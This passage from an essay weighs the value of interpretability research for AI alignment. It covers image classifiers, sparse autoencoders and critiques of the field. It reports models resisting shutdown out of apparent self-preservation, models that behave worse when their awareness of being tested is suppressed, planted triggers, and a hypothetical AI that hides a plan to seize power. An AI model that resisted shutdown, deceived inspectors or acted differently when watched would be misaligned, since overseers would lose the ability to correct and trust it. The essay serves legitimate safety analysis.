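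Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave the usual answer in a 2025 interview with Wiblin. Researchers can see every connection and activation in a network, and they can repeat a run exactly while changing one thing, which neuroscientists can't do with a person. For example, to find where a model stores a fact, they ask it which sport Michael Jordan plays, then ask about Babe Ruth. They repeat the Babe Ruth run but replace the activations in one part of the model with those from the Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the information.

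Perfect access to a network makes experiments much easier, but the results can still be complicated. Filan was right that researchers would have to stop inspecting everything by hand, and sparse autoencoders now produce lists of features automatically. But according to Wiblin, the autoencoders that Nanda's team made for Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as GPT-3.

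Olah thought critics risked changing their standard as the research progressed. He wrote that in 2013 nobody expected so much progress on vision models, and many people thought it was impossible to really understand them. Once researchers had made some progress, critics replied that models that used language, could plan or were much larger would be different. He called the concern reasonable, and language models did turn out to be different. But his point still partly holds, because researchers have since traced individual computations in a commercial language model.

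How much progress this represents depends partly on how one measures it. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, estimated that the curve-detector work explained about 50% of the loss, but gave no source for the figure. The commenter thought this was probably well under 10% of what there was to explain, because most of a network's complexity goes into its last improvements. If a network's score rose by one point with each tenfold increase in size, a network with 10,000 neurons would score four points more than a network with one. An explanation that recovered two of those points would only match a network with 100 neurons, which is 1% of the size.

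Filan also knew of nobody who had learned anything about Go by looking inside a Go program, as microscope AI would require. Nobody even knew whether Go programs used the mathematical theory of a game's last moves, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out. Charbel-Raphaël (2023) made the same objection to microscope AI in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

Later work on chess is a partial counterexample. Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues found concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself to play, and used them to teach grandmasters ideas that were new to them. Charbel-Raphaël later called this very good work but thought it closer to a detailed study of the program's behaviour, guided by its internals. Still, the internals helped people find something they had not learned from the program's games alone, and the researchers didn't need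 a complete account of the network.

### Too late, or the wrong priority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, worried mainly that progress would be too slow. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a transcript of a September 2021 online chat published that November, he predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that researchers facing a dangerous AI would have a picture of some interesting attention pattern in layer 47 when they needed to know whether the AI was plotting to kill them. But he also called Olah exceptional in the field for even trying to do work that might lead to something important.

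Yudkowsky claimed that even the early start on image classifiers would not be enough, which is hardly an argument against making it. If understanding networks takes a long time and little time is left, starting early is better than starting late, as long as the work leads in the right direction. By 2025, researchers could do more than he had imagined in his example. They could follow a model's plan for a rhyme and suppress its awareness of being tested, but they still couldn't establish from a model's internals that it was not plotting anything.

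*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to the critics, also treats timing as the most important objection. It says some strange form of AGI will very likely arrive before researchers have even rough tools for tracking deception. But it compares the field to early twentieth-century physics, when researchers had many new ways to probe atoms but didn't know which of their discoveries were fundamental. On this view, some investment is sensible because the tools might arrive in time, even if the chance is below 50%.

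Charbel-Raphaël, who taught courses on AI safety, argued more broadly that some other method would probably work better for nearly every proposed use of interpretability. In Charbel-Raphaël's view, researchers usually notice a new ability by testing a model's behaviour and explain it afterwards. For example, a company would most likely discover deception in one of its models by prompting the model and reading its answers.

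Charbel-Raphaël also questions whether a complete list of features would make a model safe. A feature for guns may mean that a model is dangerous, or only that it can recognize a dangerous object. Abilities such as hacking depend on many individually harmless features. He adds that several academic projects had already labelled neurons in vision networks automatically without changing how anyone makes vision systems safer.

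That last point is the most relevant to the early research, and it is mostly fair. Interpretability tools have found faults in image classifiers, but mainly in studies designed to test the tools. The point about features is less decisive. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* suggests that auditors might not need to examine every feature, just as an engineer can check a bridge without examining each crystal in the steel. If only a few high-level behaviours are active at each token, checking those for deception might take little work. Nobody has shown that language models can be divided up this way, and the author offers the idea only as a plausible story.

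Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to judging basic research by its expected uses. In a reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he pointed out that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding what it was. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this would justify any research, so people still have to compare specific programmes. This seems right. Ngo's argument is a good reason to support some research without a clear application, but it is no help in deciding how much of a small field should work on it. At one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability, and Ngo agreed that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

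The critique had quoted Hubinger's doubts about detecting deception. He replied that he thought the other methods were even harder. For instance, a model that reasons in English might not write down its deception in a form that people can recognize. In practice, reading the reasoning has sometimes worked very well. Nanda told Wiblin about models that had resisted being shut down while solving maths problems, apparently out of self-preservation. His colleague read their reasoning and found, without needing to look at activations, that they thought they had to finish the problems. When the instructions gave priority to allowing the shutdown, the models stopped resisting.

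Charbel-Raphaël later softened some of these judgements. Sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, and calling it "out of reach" to detect deception was now a little too strong. The fear that interpretability would speed up AI also seemed mostly wrong. But Charbel-Raphaël still could not name a technique for studying a model's mechanisms that beat simpler methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

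### What a classifier without goals can teach

An image classifier has no goals and no reason to deceive anyone, so even a complete understanding of one might seem irrelevant to the systems that worry people most. The difference comes from training. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries to choose the action a in each state s that maximizes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, V is the expected reward from then on, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. In CoinRun, a jump that brings no immediate reward can put the agent within reach of the coin, so V(s′) matters. A classifier's output, such as "Siberian husky", has no effect on which photograph comes next, so V(s′) is the same whatever the output is, and only r depends on it.

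*Transparency and AGI safety* describes ordinary supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning, in which the learner moves to a random new state after every answer. Such training doesn't favour giving up something now for an advantage later, as a deceptive system would. The essay also lists traits that make a system more of an agent, such as planning over long periods and acting across unrelated domains, neither of which InceptionV1 does. Olah agreed that reinforcement-learning agents can go wrong in many more ways than models trained only to label or predict.

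This excludes some important questions, but not all of them:

| Question for alignment research | Whether a classifier can help |
|---|---|
| Has the network learned a shortcut that its builders didn't intend? | Yes |
| Can auditors find a rare trigger that someone has planted? | Yes |
| Can someone alter a network so that its visualizations mislead people? | Yes |
| If training rewards a network for looking good to a tool, does the tool stop working? | Partly |
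| Which goal is the network pursuing? | No, this needs at least an agent like the one in CoinRun |
| Does the network behave differently when it suspects a test? | No |
| Would the network hide its aims from an inspector? | No |

In the second and third cases, the deception comes from a person rather than from the network. This makes the test easier to run, because the researchers know the right answer. The test is probably also easier to pass, because the network has no information about the tools and doesn't adapt to them.

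Hubinger had accepted this limit in 2019, when he restricted his case for auditing to systems that don't try to deceive the tools. A deceptive system might be hard to catch even when it isn't hiding anything. In a passage that Charbel-Raphaël quotes, Hubinger compares such a system to a factory-cleaning robot, which has no need to plan for waking up in a jungle. A model may have no plan to seize power until an opportunity arises, so an auditor who examines its reasoning beforehand will find no such plan. Planted triggers in classifiers are a rough analogue, because they have little effect on how the classifier handles ordinary photographs.

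Readers of *Zoom In* also argued about partial understanding. One asked what good it would do to explain 95% of a network if the other 5% contained the dangerous part. Hubinger thought that something as significant as deception would stay hidden there only if the network were actively concealing it. Another commenter replied that important computations can be hard to untangle even when the network isn't concealing them.

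The image research provides evidence for the second view. Careful researchers missed the curve detectors that Gorton found between the known ones, and the CoinRun agent's other ways of detecting saws, even though nothing was concealing them. These are much smaller things than a hidden aim, so Hubinger could still be right about deception.

He and Steinhardt both put more hope in prevention. Steinhardt wrote that people who already had a deceptive AI much smarter than themselves would have lost, so the task is to keep training from producing one. *Transparency and AGI safety* likewise suggests stopping a model while it is still acquiring a dangerous ability. Tools developed on models that don't deceive might be enough to do this, if the tools also work on much larger models and detect the change early.

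### Nanda's retreat from full understanding

The image-classifier research helped convince Nanda that reverse engineering a network was possible, but by July 2025 he no longer expected the field to reach its most ambitious goal in time. According to Wiblin, Nanda had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

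The team gave several technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and features can be spread across layers as well as neurons. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the first part did. Models also increasingly use long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which makes a full account much more complicated than an explanation of one output.

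Google DeepMind now chooses tasks that resemble a real safety problem and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a single direction from its activations, its rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) drew the same lesson from the case.

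The team had expected classifiers built on sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary ones, but mostly they did not. The researchers concluded that they could have found this out much sooner by measuring success on practical tasks instead of reconstruction error.

Nanda has not given up on interpretability. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that it should be one safeguard among several, and that methods based on a model's behaviour have problems that are about as hard. His lowered expectations undermine the hope for a faithful, readable version of an entire network, which was the main reason for studying InceptionV1 so thoroughly, but audits that catch only some problems don't depend on having such a version.

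Leo Gao, who led the study of sparse autoencoders on GPT-4, thinks the ambitious goal is still viable. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he cites steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, including OpenAI's work on models with sparse weights. He argues that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to find out what is going wrong. One sceptic replied that no person could hold a full understanding of a model in their head, because the model reflects so much of the world's detail.

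Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers keep finding meaningful structure in networks. For instance, Goodfire could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. The company also expects AI agents to take over most of the analysis, and guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full-time. These are good reasons to continue, but finding more structure doesn't show that researchers will eventually explain everything in a network.

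The two sides are closer than they may seem. Google DeepMind calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to stop pursuing it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each approach gets something important right and misses something. But Google DeepMind also recommends that researchers usually wait for more capable models when the best available test tasks are very limited, which would have counted against much early alignment research.

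### What would have happened otherwise

Waiting was clearly right for research on whether a model can detect that it is being tested, since no model in 2018 could have provided a useful example. There was less to gain by waiting to study how a network stores features, and starting early took up the time of only a handful of people. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* observes that even someone who prefers to wait and see should hope that somebody else starts early.

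The same people could have studied language models instead. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed the neuron's value, the network wrote positive or negative text to match. Google researchers published the transformer design the same year. Elhage's group later found induction heads in two-layer models that were small enough to train soon after the design was published, so someone could probably have made that discovery by 2018 or 2019.

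Studying language models would not have avoided the objection about goals, since those models only predicted text. It would have brought the work closer to the systems that later mattered, and researchers would have noticed sooner that reading neurons one by one didn't work well in language models. But getting started would have been harder. With an image classifier, a person can see at a glance that a picture shows a curve and that the weights are arranged along one. Olah and his colleagues struggled with the neurons of language models even though they already had the idea of a circuit. Without that idea, they might have taken longer to find a circuit.

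Academic researchers without safety motives would have supplied much of the rest. Bau's group was already measuring what individual neurons respond to, and other researchers had used sparse coding to separate the meanings of words. In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained simple probes on the layers of image classifiers. Nanda's team now finds probes and single directions among the most useful methods, and the detailed study of InceptionV1 seems to have contributed little to either.

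Interpreting a network's weights was the part of this research least likely to have happened anyway, since hardly anyone else was doing it and conferences had little reason to reward it. Through this work, the Clarity team found a network that spread its car feature across dog-detecting neurons, which gave researchers a concrete reason to look for superposition in trained networks.

The research also drew people into the field. According to Wiblin, interpretability of this kind grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. The success of language models would have attracted many of them anyway, so the early work probably sped up the field's growth by a few years at most. Whether that was good for alignment depends partly on what those researchers would otherwise have done, and Charbel-Raphaël thinks many of them should have worked on something else.
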